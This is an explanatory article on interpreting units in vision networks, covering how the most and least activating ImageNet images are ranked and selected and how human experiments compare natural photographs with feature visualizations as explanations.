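# Most and Least Activating Natural Images as a Test of Feature Explanations in Vision Networks

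## Units, activations and explanations

A vision network is a neural network that passes an image's pixel values through a stack of layers to produce an output, such as the name of the object in the picture. The layers between input and output contain thousands of components, each of which turns an image into a number. What a component responds to is learned during training, and researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such networks work internally, try to identify it afterwards. A common method is to run the network on a large collection of images and look at the ones that give a component its highest and lowest numbers.

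Researchers can also use the recorded numbers to test an explanation of a component. A person who has studied a good explanation should be able to look at two unfamiliar images and pick the one for which the component outputs the higher number. Comparing the component's actual outputs shows whether the choice was right. Here, a *unit* is the part of the network being explained, its *activation* is the single number it outputs for an image, and the *probing dataset* is the set of images on which researchers record activations. Most published experiments take these images from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million images for training and 50,000 for validation.

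### How a unit turns an image into one number

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, and its sums form a grid called a feature map or channel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes an early eight-layer network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers. Later layers apply their filters to the grids of the layer before, so their channels respond to larger and more complex patterns. In this network, those patterns include corners in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole keyboards in the fifth.

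Either a single cell of the grid or the whole channel could count as the unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a study of the image classifier GoogLeNet (also known as Inception V1), sets out both options and mostly uses the channel. This is a natural choice, because one filter produces every number in the grid and the cells differ only in the part of the image they cover. But a channel yields thousands of numbers per image, and ranking images requires one. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, take the mean over the grid:

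$$a(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{w=1}^{W} A_{h,w}(x)$$

Here $A_{h,w}(x)$ is the channel's value at row $h$ and column $w$ for image $x$, and $H$ and $W$ are the grid's height and width. The values are taken before the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so an activation can be negative. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, use the same mean for the channels of several other convolutional networks.

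Averaging loses information. On a 55 by 55 grid, an image that produces a value of 10 at 30 positions and zero elsewhere has a mean of about 0.1, and so does an image that produces 0.1 everywhere. The first image might contain one small, perfect instance of a pattern, and the second a faint trace of it throughout. Using the maximum instead of the mean would give the two images values that differ by a factor of 100.

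A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding filters over it. It represents each patch by a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of blocks. Within a block, an attention layer moves information between patches, and a feed-forward layer then processes each patch separately. In the widely used model ViT-B16, the list has 768 entries, except inside the feed-forward layer, where it expands to 3,072 and shrinks back. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) define a unit by taking the same entry from every patch's list and summing over patches. Since every image has the same number of patches, the sum ranks images exactly as a mean would.

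They also looked for units inside the attention layers, but the synthetic images they made for those units were unintelligible, so they chose the expanded feed-forward layer. They hypothesize that many concepts have to share space when there are only 768 entries, but can be kept apart when there are 3,072. Later work has mostly made a similar choice. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) takes its neurons from the first linear step of the same layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues examine only feed-forward layers in their transformers. Findings about "transformer units" therefore concern a part of the network that researchers chose partly because its units looked interpretable.

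A unit can be any direction in a layer's activation space, not only a component that the network's designers built. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) writes the activation of hidden unit $i$ as $\langle \phi(x), e_i\rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ lists all the activations in a layer and $e_i$ is a vector with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Replacing $e_i$ with any other vector still gives one number per image. According to *Feature Visualization*, random directions often look interpretable, though less often than individual neurons.

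### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoder features

Some units, called *polysemantic units*, respond strongly to several unrelated things. The standard example is channel 55 in the GoogLeNet layer mixed4e. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthetic images made to activate the channel contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. (A channel that responds to footballs, golf balls and tennis balls is not polysemantic, because one idea covers them all.) Olah and colleagues suggest that the cause is superposition, in which the network spreads each feature over many units and so fits in more features than it has units. Polysemantic units make a network much harder to analyse, because when a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, an analyst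 has 25 possible connections to consider instead of one. The units are also harder to explain, because a person who has seen only the cat images has no reason to expect the unit to respond to cars.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to pull such mixtures apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a few active components. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the technique to CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. An encoder turns a vector $v$ of $d$ activations into a usually longer vector $\phi(v)$, and a decoder turns that back into an approximation $\hat v$:

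$$\phi(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\top}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{dec}^{\top}\phi(v)+b$$

In the simplest version, training minimises $\lVert v-\hat v\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total activity, which pushes most entries of $\phi(v)$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The CLIP experiments use a variant that caps the number of active entries at 20, and $\phi(v)$ has between one and 64 times as many entries as $v$. Each entry of $\phi(v)$ is a *sparse autoencoder feature*, and it gives one activation per image if the autoencoder receives one vector per image. To get that single vector from CLIP, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) uses the class token, an extra vector that represents the whole image. For the model DINOv3, it uses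 an average over positions.

Sparse autoencoder features tend to be cleaner than the units they replace. For example, an original CLIP neuron fires for both cellphones and rulers, while an autoencoder feature may fire only for parrots. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated features consistently higher than raw neurons without knowing which were which. But some features fire for a loose assortment of objects, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among them, so they need testing like any other unit.

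### From preferred stimuli to the top nine images

The practice of explaining a unit by what excites it comes from the study of the brain. *Circuits and Synapses* names Horace Barlow's work on retinal cells as a forerunner of the experiments that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began on the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. Light and dark spots, which excite retinal cells, had little effect on cells in the cortex. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that one day in 1958, after hours of recording from a single cell, Hubel and Wiesel slid a black dot into the ophthalmoscope and the cell went off "like a machine gun". Such cells respond to an edge at a particular orientation. Physiologists came to speak of a cell's preferred stimulus, and later found cells whose preferred stimuli were faces or particular celebrities.

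Research on artificial networks adopted both the idea and the method. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) cites several earlier works that searched for images that maximise the activation of one hidden unit and treated that unit as a meaningful feature. In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest activations for each feature map, rather than only the strongest, to show how much the input could vary while the unit kept responding. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe inspecting the top nine images as common practice, but warn that all nine may show only one of several kinds of thing that activate the unit.

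Neuroscientists have since adopted the large-scale version of this method, which began in their field. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, trained network models to predict the responses of neurons in macaque visual cortex, ran them on 1.2 million ImageNet images and collected the most and least activating images for each neuron. Many neurons were selective for two distinct features, one that raised their firing above an elevated baseline and another that suppressed it. For these neurons, the least activating images are as informative as the most activating ones, which would be unexpected under the older view that a cell stays silent until its preferred stimulus appears.

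### Three kinds of explanation

The simplest explanation of a unit is a set of natural example images, which are photographs from the probing dataset that activate it very strongly, often shown beside others that activate it very weakly. Their drawback is that a photograph usually contains several things, and the unit may respond to only one of them. The strongest images for a unit that responds to feathers would mostly show birds, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, and so would also contain beaks, claws and blue sky. Zeiler and Fergus found a channel whose top image patches seemed to have nothing in common until they traced the activations back to the pixels responsible and saw that the channel was responding to grass in the background. Ghiasi and colleagues found a transformer unit whose strongest validation image shows a lizard on a gravel road, but its activation was high on the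 patches of gravel and low on the lizard. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* addresses this problem by marking the most active patch in each image, and reports that this makes features considerably easier to interpret.

*Feature visualization* makes an image instead of finding one. It starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed:

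$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. The attraction is causal. Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the activation, so a feather unit should yield feathers and no sky. Left to itself, though, the procedure produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly and looks like nothing. Researchers therefore constrain it, for instance by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, by shifting and rotating the image between steps, or by searching only among the outputs of an image generator. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges the price: the stronger the constraint, the more lifelike the picture, and the harder it is to tell what came from the unit and what from the constraint.

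How often people can interpret the synthetic images depends heavily on the network and the layer. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained* (2020) tested images for units of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. In two of its hidden layers, fewer than 5% of units had images that people could consistently interpret. There is no agreed method for making such images for transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues chose not to use Ghiasi and colleagues' method because, they argued, one of its steps adds so much noise that it amounts to a random search for activating images, and the images are unintelligible without that step.

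Viewers have to interpret both kinds of picture for themselves. *Network Dissection* (2017) instead matches units automatically to labelled concepts, on the grounds that visualizations reduce a network to images "which themselves must be interpreted". A *verbal description* may be a word, a phrase or a sentence, written by a person or a machine. It is more specific than a set of pictures, since nine photographs of birds could fit either "feathers" or "birds", which are different claims. A description can also be false, whereas top-ranked photographs activate the unit strongly by definition, as *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) observes, though they can still give a misleading idea of what it usually responds to.

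### What counts as ground truth

Take a unit with activation $a$ and two images $x_1$ and $x_2$. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute whether $a(x_1) > a(x_2)$ and get the same answer. The tests use this ordering as the ground truth for scoring an explanation. The ordering depends on a few conventions: the layer, whether the activation is taken before or after the ReLU, the rule for combining positions, and how the image is resized and cropped. Changing from the mean to the maximum can reverse the order of two images, as the example of the 55 by 55 grid suggests. Once the conventions are fixed, the ordering has no measurement error, unlike in work on real neurons. Karantzas and colleagues ranked images by a model's predictions and kept only neurons whose predicted and recorded average responses correlated above 0.4. That threshold was met by 98% of neurons in the primary visual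 area V1 but only 52% in the intermediate area V4.

No label in the weights or activations identifies the concept a unit stands for, and ImageNet's class labels record what a photograph shows, which may have little to do with why a unit responded to it. Suppose one observer believes that a unit responds to feathers and another believes that it responds to birds. They will give the same answer on almost any pair of photographs in which only one contains a bird. Only images that separate the two ideas, such as a photograph of a feather boa, could show which observer is right, and a probing dataset may contain few of them. A correct choice is thus evidence that an explanation helps predict the unit's activation on images like those in the test, but weaker evidence that it names the right concept.

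Olah and colleagues show that supporting a unit's name takes much more evidence than strongly activating photographs. Such photographs are one of seven lines of evidence they offer that certain GoogLeNet units detect curves. The others include feature visualizations, artificial curves drawn at controlled angles, photographs rotated until one unit stops responding and the next in the family starts, and a set of handwritten weights that reproduces much of the units' behaviour. Even this evidence does not rule out that the units also respond to some rare second stimulus.

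Asking what a unit stands for also assumes that the network stores its features in single units rather than spreading them across many. Zimmermann and colleagues openly make this assumption. They argue that the approach cannot be entirely misguided, because people given example images predict activations better than chance, but they accept that this does not rule out other ways of encoding features.

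## How the most and least activating images are selected

Researchers rank the images in the probing dataset by how strongly they activate a unit, then take images from both ends of the ranking. Some serve as reference images, which explain the unit to an observer, and others as query images, which test what the observer has understood. The main studies all follow a procedure that Borowski and colleagues set out, but they differ in which dataset they rank and which of the extreme images they hold back as queries.

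### From photographs to a ranked list

Borowski and colleagues ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for channels of GoogLeNet. They resized each image to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped it to the central 224 by 224, and normalised the pixel values to the network's input scale. They then ran the network on each image, averaged each channel's activations over its grid, and sorted the images by that average.

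One run over the dataset is enough to select the images for every unit, because the network computes all its channels to produce its output. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied the method to 835 vision models in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, and evaluating all the units of a model took less than an hour on average on a graphics processor. By comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues needed between two and 90 minutes to generate a single batch of feature visualizations for one unit in their 2023 experiments.

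The next decision is how many images to take from each end. A trial that shows nine reference images from each end also needs one query from each end, which makes ten. Borowski and colleagues wanted 20 such sets for every channel, so that up to 20 participants could each see different images:

$$(N_{\text{stimuli}}+1)\cdot N_{\text{batches}} = (9+1)\cdot 20 = 200$$

They therefore planned to use the 200 most activating and the 200 least activating images, or 0.4% of the dataset from each end. The test does not use the other 49,600 images.

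### Bins and batches

Borowski and colleagues divided the 200 images at each end of the list into ten bins of 20, so that no participant's references would come mostly from one part of the ranking. At the top end, the first bin held ranks 1 to 20 and the last held ranks 181 to 200. They shuffled the images within each bin and gave one image from every bin to each of 20 batches. In each batch, the image from the most extreme bin was set aside as the query and the other nine were the references. They did the same at the bottom end, where rank 1 was the lowest activation. For trials with only one reference image per end, they used two bins instead of ten.

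Binning gives every batch a similar range of activations, but it does not balance what the images show. For example, if a quarter of the top 200 images for the GoogLeNet channel that responds to both cats and cars show cars, spread evenly through the bins, there is about an 8% chance that none of the nine references shows a car when the query does. A participant who gets such a trial wrong may still have understood the references.

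Borowski and colleagues gave two reasons for making so many batches. The results would depend less on any single photograph, and participants in their first experiment would get new queries each time they saw the same channel, which they did under three conditions (natural references, synthetic references and no references). Participants learned the correct answer after every trial, so a repeated pair could have tested their memory. Using many batches also added variability, since different people answered questions about different pictures.

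After completing the experiments, Borowski and colleagues found an error in their code, which had stepped through the ranked list 10 images at a time instead of the planned 20. The result resembles ten overlapping bins, covering ranks 1 to 20, 11 to 30 and so on up to 91 to 110. Participants therefore saw images from only the top 110, not the top 200. The minimally activating queries still came from the 20 lowest images, as intended, but the maximally activating queries came from ranks 91 to 110.

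Borowski and colleagues call the bug minor, and it probably was, since rank 110 is still within the top 0.25% of the dataset. The bug also affected the queries in the same way whether the references were natural or synthetic, so it does little to explain why people did better with natural references. If anything, it made the trials slightly harder than planned, because the maximal queries were less extreme.

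### Which extreme images become queries

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) switched to the ImageNet training set and, to save computation, ranked a random subset of 599,552 images, about half of the total. They used the top 20 images for each unit as queries and the next most activating ones as references. They didn't need the least activating images, because both queries in a trial were copies of one strongly activating photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part. The observer had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. The researchers made 20 sets of images per unit, with no image in more than one set, and used ten of the sets.

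In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the full training set and reversed the order. For $t$ trials, they took the top $9t$ images as candidate references and the next $t$ as queries. They divided the candidates into nine groups of $t$ by rank and drew one image from each group for every trial. With $t = 20$, the references come from ranks 1 to 180 and the queries from ranks 181 to 200. The paper's main text describes the queries as the most and least activating images in ImageNet, which is only approximately true. (Its appendix gives the number of trials used as 100 of the 20, which must be a misprint for 10, since each unit received 30 responses at three per trial.) Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same rule for their study of 835 models.

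| Study | Images ranked | Ranks of references | Ranks of queries | Share of dataset used per end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, as planned | 50,000 (validation) | 21–200 | 1–20 | 0.4% |
| Borowski and colleagues, top end as run | 50,000 (validation) | 1–100 | 91–110 | 0.2% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 (top end only) | 599,552 (training) | 21–200 | 1–20 | 0.03% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | about 1.3 million (training) | 1–180 | 181–200 | 0.015% |
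| Zimmermann and colleagues, 835 models | about 1.3 million (training) | 1–180 | 181–200 | 0.015% |

The reversal is a fairly small change, because under either rule the references and queries come from the same narrow tail. Rank 200 among 1.3 million images is in the top 0.015%, whereas rank 20 among 50,000 is in the top 0.04%, so the later queries are more extreme relative to their dataset than the ones Borowski and colleagues had planned. People do much worse when the queries are even slightly less extreme.

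A side effect of the later rule is that the queries depend on the number of trials. Five trials would put them at ranks 46 to 50, and 20 trials put them at ranks 181 to 200, so adding one trial can change the images in all the others. Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much this affected their automated score for GoogLeNet units. The score stabilized as the number of trials approached 20, but more slowly when they rebuilt every trial each time than when they kept the earlier trials unchanged.

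### Dataset, crop and average

A larger dataset changes the variety of the extreme images as well as their activations. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class but only 50 validation images. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to one breed of dog. In the training set, all of its top 200 images could show that breed. In the validation set, at most 50 could, and the rest would have to show something else, perhaps similar breeds. An observer might reasonably describe the unit as responding to a single breed based on the training images, but to dogs in general based on the validation images. Neither dataset can reveal a response to something it does not contain.

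Cropping removes 16 pixels from each edge of the resized photograph, or about 23% of its area. Anything in that margin has no effect on the activation, so observers need to see the cropped version. Otherwise they might attribute the unit's response to an object that was cropped out. The main object in an ImageNet photograph tends to be near the centre, so the crop mostly removes background and matters most for units that respond to backgrounds, such as grass or sky.

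All four studies rank convolutional channels by their spatial mean. Using the maximum instead would change the least activating images as well as the most activating ones. An image has a low maximum only if the channel responds weakly everywhere. But an image with a small, clear example of the preferred pattern can still have a low mean if the values elsewhere are negative enough. An observer who spots that example among the minimal references could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

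### Ties at zero

Borowski and colleagues read activations before the ReLU, so their least activating images had negative values that they could rank. Reading the same channels after the ReLU can make the order at the bottom of the list meaningless, because the ReLU sets all negative values to zero.

In the deepest layers of GoogLeNet, a channel is a 7 by 7 grid of numbers. If all 49 are negative for some image, the mean after the ReLU is exactly zero. If this happens for 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images, they all tie for the 200 lowest places, and a sorting program will break the tie by some irrelevant rule, such as file order. If the files are in class order, the "least activating" images could all come from the first four ImageNet classes, which are all fish, and an observer might conclude that fish suppress the channel.

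Drawing at random from the tied images would remove this false pattern. But the minimal references would then show only that the unit is inactive for a wide range of photographs, not which images push it furthest below zero. Those images can be informative, as they were for the macaque neurons that one feature excites and another suppresses.

A typical sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on most images. These images all tie for lowest activation, so the feature's "least activating" images are chosen arbitrarily from among them. If a feature is active on fewer than 200 images, its top 200 will also include arbitrarily chosen inactive images.

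Even without ties, the ReLU can change which images rank highest. For example, on a grid of 100 positions, suppose one image produces a value of 10 at ten positions and −1 at the other 90. Its mean is 0.1 before the ReLU and 1.0 after it. A second image that produces 0.5 everywhere has a mean of 0.5 in both cases, so applying the ReLU moves the first image above the second.

Some units output practically the same number for every image, which makes the choice of their most and least activating images arbitrary. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded any unit whose highest and lowest activations on the ImageNet training set differed by less than $10^{-8}$. Of their 835 models, 256 had no such units, but these units made up more than 1% of all units in 89 models and more than 5% in 22 models.

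### Keeping queries apart from references

If a query also appears among the references, the observer can answer by finding the matching picture, without understanding the unit. Borowski and colleagues checked whether participants were paying attention by occasionally showing a copy of a reference image as the query. Participants missed 2 of 180 of these trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second. Accidental overlap would raise scores in the same way, so all the selection rules give queries and references different ranks within a trial. Different ranks do not guarantee different content. Two photographs of the same scene could have nearly identical activations, so one could be used as a query and the other as a reference.

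If the references and the correct query all show the same kind of object, an observer could also succeed by recognising that object, whatever the unit responds to. The test would then measure how well people classify photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) checked for this by counting how many of the natural reference images in each trial had the same ImageNet label as the query, and found that the overlap was low.

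This is reassuring for that experiment, but less so for the ordinary two-choice test. Both queries in the 2021 study were copies of the same photograph, so they had the same label, and recognising the object could at most suggest which part of the picture should stay visible. In the ordinary test, the queries are two different photographs, and recognising the object can be enough to choose between them.

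ImageNet's labels are also narrow: more than 100 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Nine reference images of nine breeds and a query image of a tenth would count as having no class overlap, even though all ten show dogs. Borowski and colleagues report that the channels every participant got right tended to involve clear contrasts, such as dogs against humans or food against cats. A person could answer such trials correctly by looking for dogs, even if the channel responded only to fur or snouts.

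A stricter rule could exclude from the queries any broad category that appears among the references. For a fur unit, the correct query might then be a bear or a fur coat, and the observer's choice would show whether they had noticed the fur. But a unit that responds only to dogs would have no strongly activating queries left, so it could not be tested.

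## Testing visual explanations with human observers

Borowski and colleagues devised the two-choice test to measure how much a set of reference images helps a person predict a unit's activation. Earlier experiments with human participants had examined a network's final decisions, such as the class it assigns to a photograph, rather than its intermediate units. The researchers included natural photographs as a simple baseline for feature visualizations, but participants did better with the photographs than with the visualizations.

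### A two-choice trial

Each trial shows nine minimal reference images on one side of the screen, nine maximal reference images on the other, and two query images between them. One query comes from the top of the unit's ranking and the other from the bottom, and the participant picks the one that activates the unit strongly. Participants do not know which layer the unit belongs to. For people with no background in neural networks, Borowski and colleagues called the maximal references the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query would also be a favorite.

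Participants answer by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to one of the queries. The click selects that query and rates their confidence from "not confident" to "very confident". There is no time limit, but the computer records how long each answer takes. After each answer, a green frame appears around the correct image so that participants can adjust their strategy. Lay participants in particular found this feedback helpful.

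The queries are always photographs, and only the references differ between conditions. In the natural condition, the references are photographs from the two ends of the ranking. In the synthetic condition, they are feature visualizations made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, nine optimized to raise the unit's activation and nine to lower it. A third condition has no references and measures how well people do from the queries alone.

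Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so a reliable score needs many trials. In the first experiment, each unit received ten answers per condition, and ten people who were all guessing would give eight or more correct answers about 5% of the time. The averages over many units are much more reliable than any single unit's score.

Borowski and colleagues wanted an upper bound on how helpful the references could be, so they made the task as easy as they could by taking the queries from the extremes of the ranking and showing many references. The scores below are therefore weak evidence of how well people would do with ordinary photographs.

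### Photographs against feature visualizations

Ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, took part in Experiment I, which covered 45 GoogLeNet channels. Borowski and colleagues drew 36 of these at random, four from each of nine layers, and hand-picked one more per layer that looked easy to interpret. Each participant saw every channel in all three conditions.

Participants chose correctly in 92% (±2) of trials with natural references and 82% (±4) with synthetic ones, where the margins are two standard errors. Without references, their accuracy was close to 50%, so nearly all of the improvement over chance came from the references. When participants answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references than with synthetic ones, and they were very confident much more often.

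Participants also did better with photographs on the hand-picked channels, although seven of those nine channels came from examples displayed in *Feature Visualization*. They did slightly better on the hand-picked channels than on the others, but the difference was not significant for either kind of reference alone. An analysis that combined the two kinds found a small effect.

The order was sometimes reversed for individual channels. Only four of the ten participants answered correctly for one channel in the layer mixed4d with synthetic references, while nine did with photographs. For a channel in mixed5b, nine were right with synthetic images and four with photographs. Borowski and colleagues thought the difficult references in both cases were too varied to suggest a common theme. Ten answers per channel is a small sample, but the reversals are a reason to look at both kinds of image when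 studying a particular unit.

Experiment II tested whether the result depended on participants' expertise and how many reference images they saw. Ten experts and 13 lay people took part, and the trials covered 80 randomly chosen channels from five layers. The references were either natural or synthetic, with either one or nine images per extreme, and showed either the maximal extreme alone or both extremes. Each participant completed 20 trials for each of the eight combinations, or 160 in total.

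Experts did no better than lay people (p = 0.44). A group of 23 is too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result gave the researchers some reason to recruit lay participants online in later studies.

Participants were more accurate when they saw more reference images, and the gain was larger for photographs than for synthetic images. With a single maximally activating image, they were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and 64% if it was synthetic. With nine maximally and nine minimally activating images, accuracy rose to 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. A plausible reason is that comparing several photographs helps people narrow down what the unit responds to, whereas a feature visualization already leaves out most of the irrelevant content. Some participants also said that the minimally activating images were crucial because they could rule out the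 query image that resembled those references, a shortcut that causes problems when researchers compare networks.

The synthetic score of 72% is ten points lower than in Experiment I, although the references were presented in the same way. The nine hand-picked channels in Experiment I can explain only part of the drop, because even if participants had answered every trial on them correctly, accuracy on the other 36 would have been about 78%. The rest of the drop is presumably due to different channels and different participants. The advantage of natural over synthetic images is therefore more certain than its size, which was ten points in one experiment and 19 in the other.

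In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison online with 260 crowd workers, each of whom saw only one kind of reference. In the laboratory, each participant had seen the same channels with both kinds, so someone who worked out a channel from natural references could have used that knowledge in the synthetic trials. The online workers were still more accurate with natural references (84%) than with synthetic ones (65%). In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found that natural references were also more helpful for other convolutional networks, including one trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, whose feature visualizations were unusually helpful.

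Participants' impressions of the synthetic images varied widely. Before the main trials, Borowski and colleagues asked them to rate, from −100 to +100, how intuitively feature visualizations explained strongly activating photographs for three channels. The average rating was roughly neutral, even though the channels came from the hand-picked examples. When participants in Experiment II rated the same channels again at the end, ratings improved significantly for only one. A few participants described the synthetic images as exhausting to understand.

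### The advantage of natural references

The natural references may have had an unfair advantage because, like the queries, they were photographs with extreme activations. Participants who saw them could compare photographs with photographs, whereas those who saw synthetic references had to match swirling, oddly coloured patterns to something in a photograph.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two replies. First, people who want to explain a network mostly want to know how its units behave on natural images, so natural queries are the right test. Second, advocates of feature visualization present its freedom from natural images as a strength, because the optimization can isolate exactly what a unit responds to. If this isolation gave people a more precise understanding of the unit, it should have helped them with photographs too.

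These replies are convincing if the goal is to predict activations on photographs, but they do not show that people who saw photographs better understood what the unit responds to. In the two-choice test, participants can use any cue that the references and the correct query share. A participant who mistakes a feather unit for a bird unit will usually still choose correctly, and may do so faster than one who has seen synthetic feathers and has to look for them in the query.

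The synthetic reference images in Experiment I also activated units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization once an image activated the unit as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. An image can therefore activate a unit as strongly as the most activating ImageNet photographs and still be useless to a human observer.

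### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann and colleagues designed a different test in 2021 in response to comments from reviewers and audiences on this first study. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how a change to the image will affect the unit's activation. They chose to change a photograph by covering part of it.

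The experiment used 18 GoogLeNet channels, two from each of nine layers, with ten strongly activating photographs per channel. For each photograph, the researchers considered every possible position for a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the image, filled with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. They used two copies of the photograph as queries, one with the square placed where it left the channel's activation highest and one with it placed where it left the activation lowest. Participants saw the original photograph, both copies and nine maximal references, and had to choose the copy that activated the channel more, which in effect meant working out which square hid the part of the photograph that mattered for the activation.

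Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, and each worker completed 18 main trials without feedback. Four groups saw different reference images: feature visualizations, photographs, a mixture of five photographs and four feature visualizations, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. The fifth group saw no references.

Accuracy was 67% with feature visualizations (the paper's abstract gives 68%), 66% to 67% in the other three conditions with references, and 60% without references. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

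| Test | Natural references | Synthetic references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, nine images per extreme | 92% | 82% | close to 50% |
| Experiment II, nine images per extreme | 91% | 72% | not tested |
| Experiment II, one maximal image | 73% | 64% | not tested |
| Online repeat of Experiment I | 84% | 65% | not tested |
| Occlusion test, nine maximal images | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |

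The occlusion test is a stricter test of causal understanding because its two queries differ only in what the squares hide. In the ordinary test, participants can succeed by noticing any difference between the photographs that correlates with the unit's activation. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, a participant who has identified the eyes can easily answer the occlusion test, but one who thinks the unit responds to dogs in general has little reason to prefer a square covering the eyes to one covering the flank.

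The test does not remove every shortcut. People without reference images scored ten points above chance, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that simple rules could achieve this. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform part of the image, such as a patch of sky. People with reference images scored only about four points higher than these rules, which require no knowledge of the unit. In the ordinary test, by contrast, natural reference images raised people's accuracy from near chance to over 90%.

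The photographs may have lost their lead because much of it came from overall resemblance between photographs, which cannot help when both queries show the same scene. But the occlusion task was also harder, and scores in all the conditions with reference images fell within a narrow range just above the unaided score, which left little room for a difference to show. Each score also had a margin of error of three to five points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for either kind of image. The results do count against the claim that feature visualizations give people a much better causal understanding than photographs do.

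The blurred condition showed participants where to look in each reference photograph. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports that a similar cue, marking the most active patch, helps interpretation considerably. In the occlusion test, however, participants did no better in the blurred condition than with ordinary photographs. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers.

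Participants' accuracy depended more on the unit than on the type of reference. They did well on a channel in the eighth layer that seemed to respond to yellow and black patterns, but clearly worse than chance on one in the second layer. They also did better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. In some trials the effects were similar, so even someone who understood the unit might have found the choice difficult. Participants given the same synthetic references agreed relatively little with one another, which suggests that they interpreted the images differently.

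The square's fixed size and shape limit the test, because it may hide only part of the relevant pattern or several things at once. It also adds straight edges that were not in the photograph. To check whether this disturbed the network, Zimmermann and colleagues compared its five most likely classes before and after covering, and found agreement for 97.8% of the images. This suggests that the square had little effect on the network's output, but a channel in an early layer might still respond to its edges.

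### Newer feature visualization methods

These experiments tested a network from 2014 and a visualization method from 2017, with settings that the researchers did not tune for each layer. The results may not hold for newer methods, at least two of which researchers have tested with versions of the occlusion test.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a method called MACO. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its alignment). On deep networks, the 2017 method tends to put too much strength into the finest waves, which makes the images hard to read. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimizes only the phases:

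$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; a\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. The fixed magnitudes of these waves are in $r$, and their phases are in $\varphi$. During optimization, the method also adds noise to the image and crops it at random, so that the result does not depend on exact pixel values.

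Fel and colleagues tried the original placement of the squares in a pilot study. The harmless square often landed on the background, and people without references scored 83%. For the main study, the researchers placed the harmless square on a different object or on another part of the same object. They analysed data from 174 participants, who answered questions about units for 19 classes in three networks, including a vision transformer. Compared with having no references, MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 or 2.5, depending on whether a mask hid their less important areas. MACO images also helped more than images made with the 2017 method, which did not help significantly.

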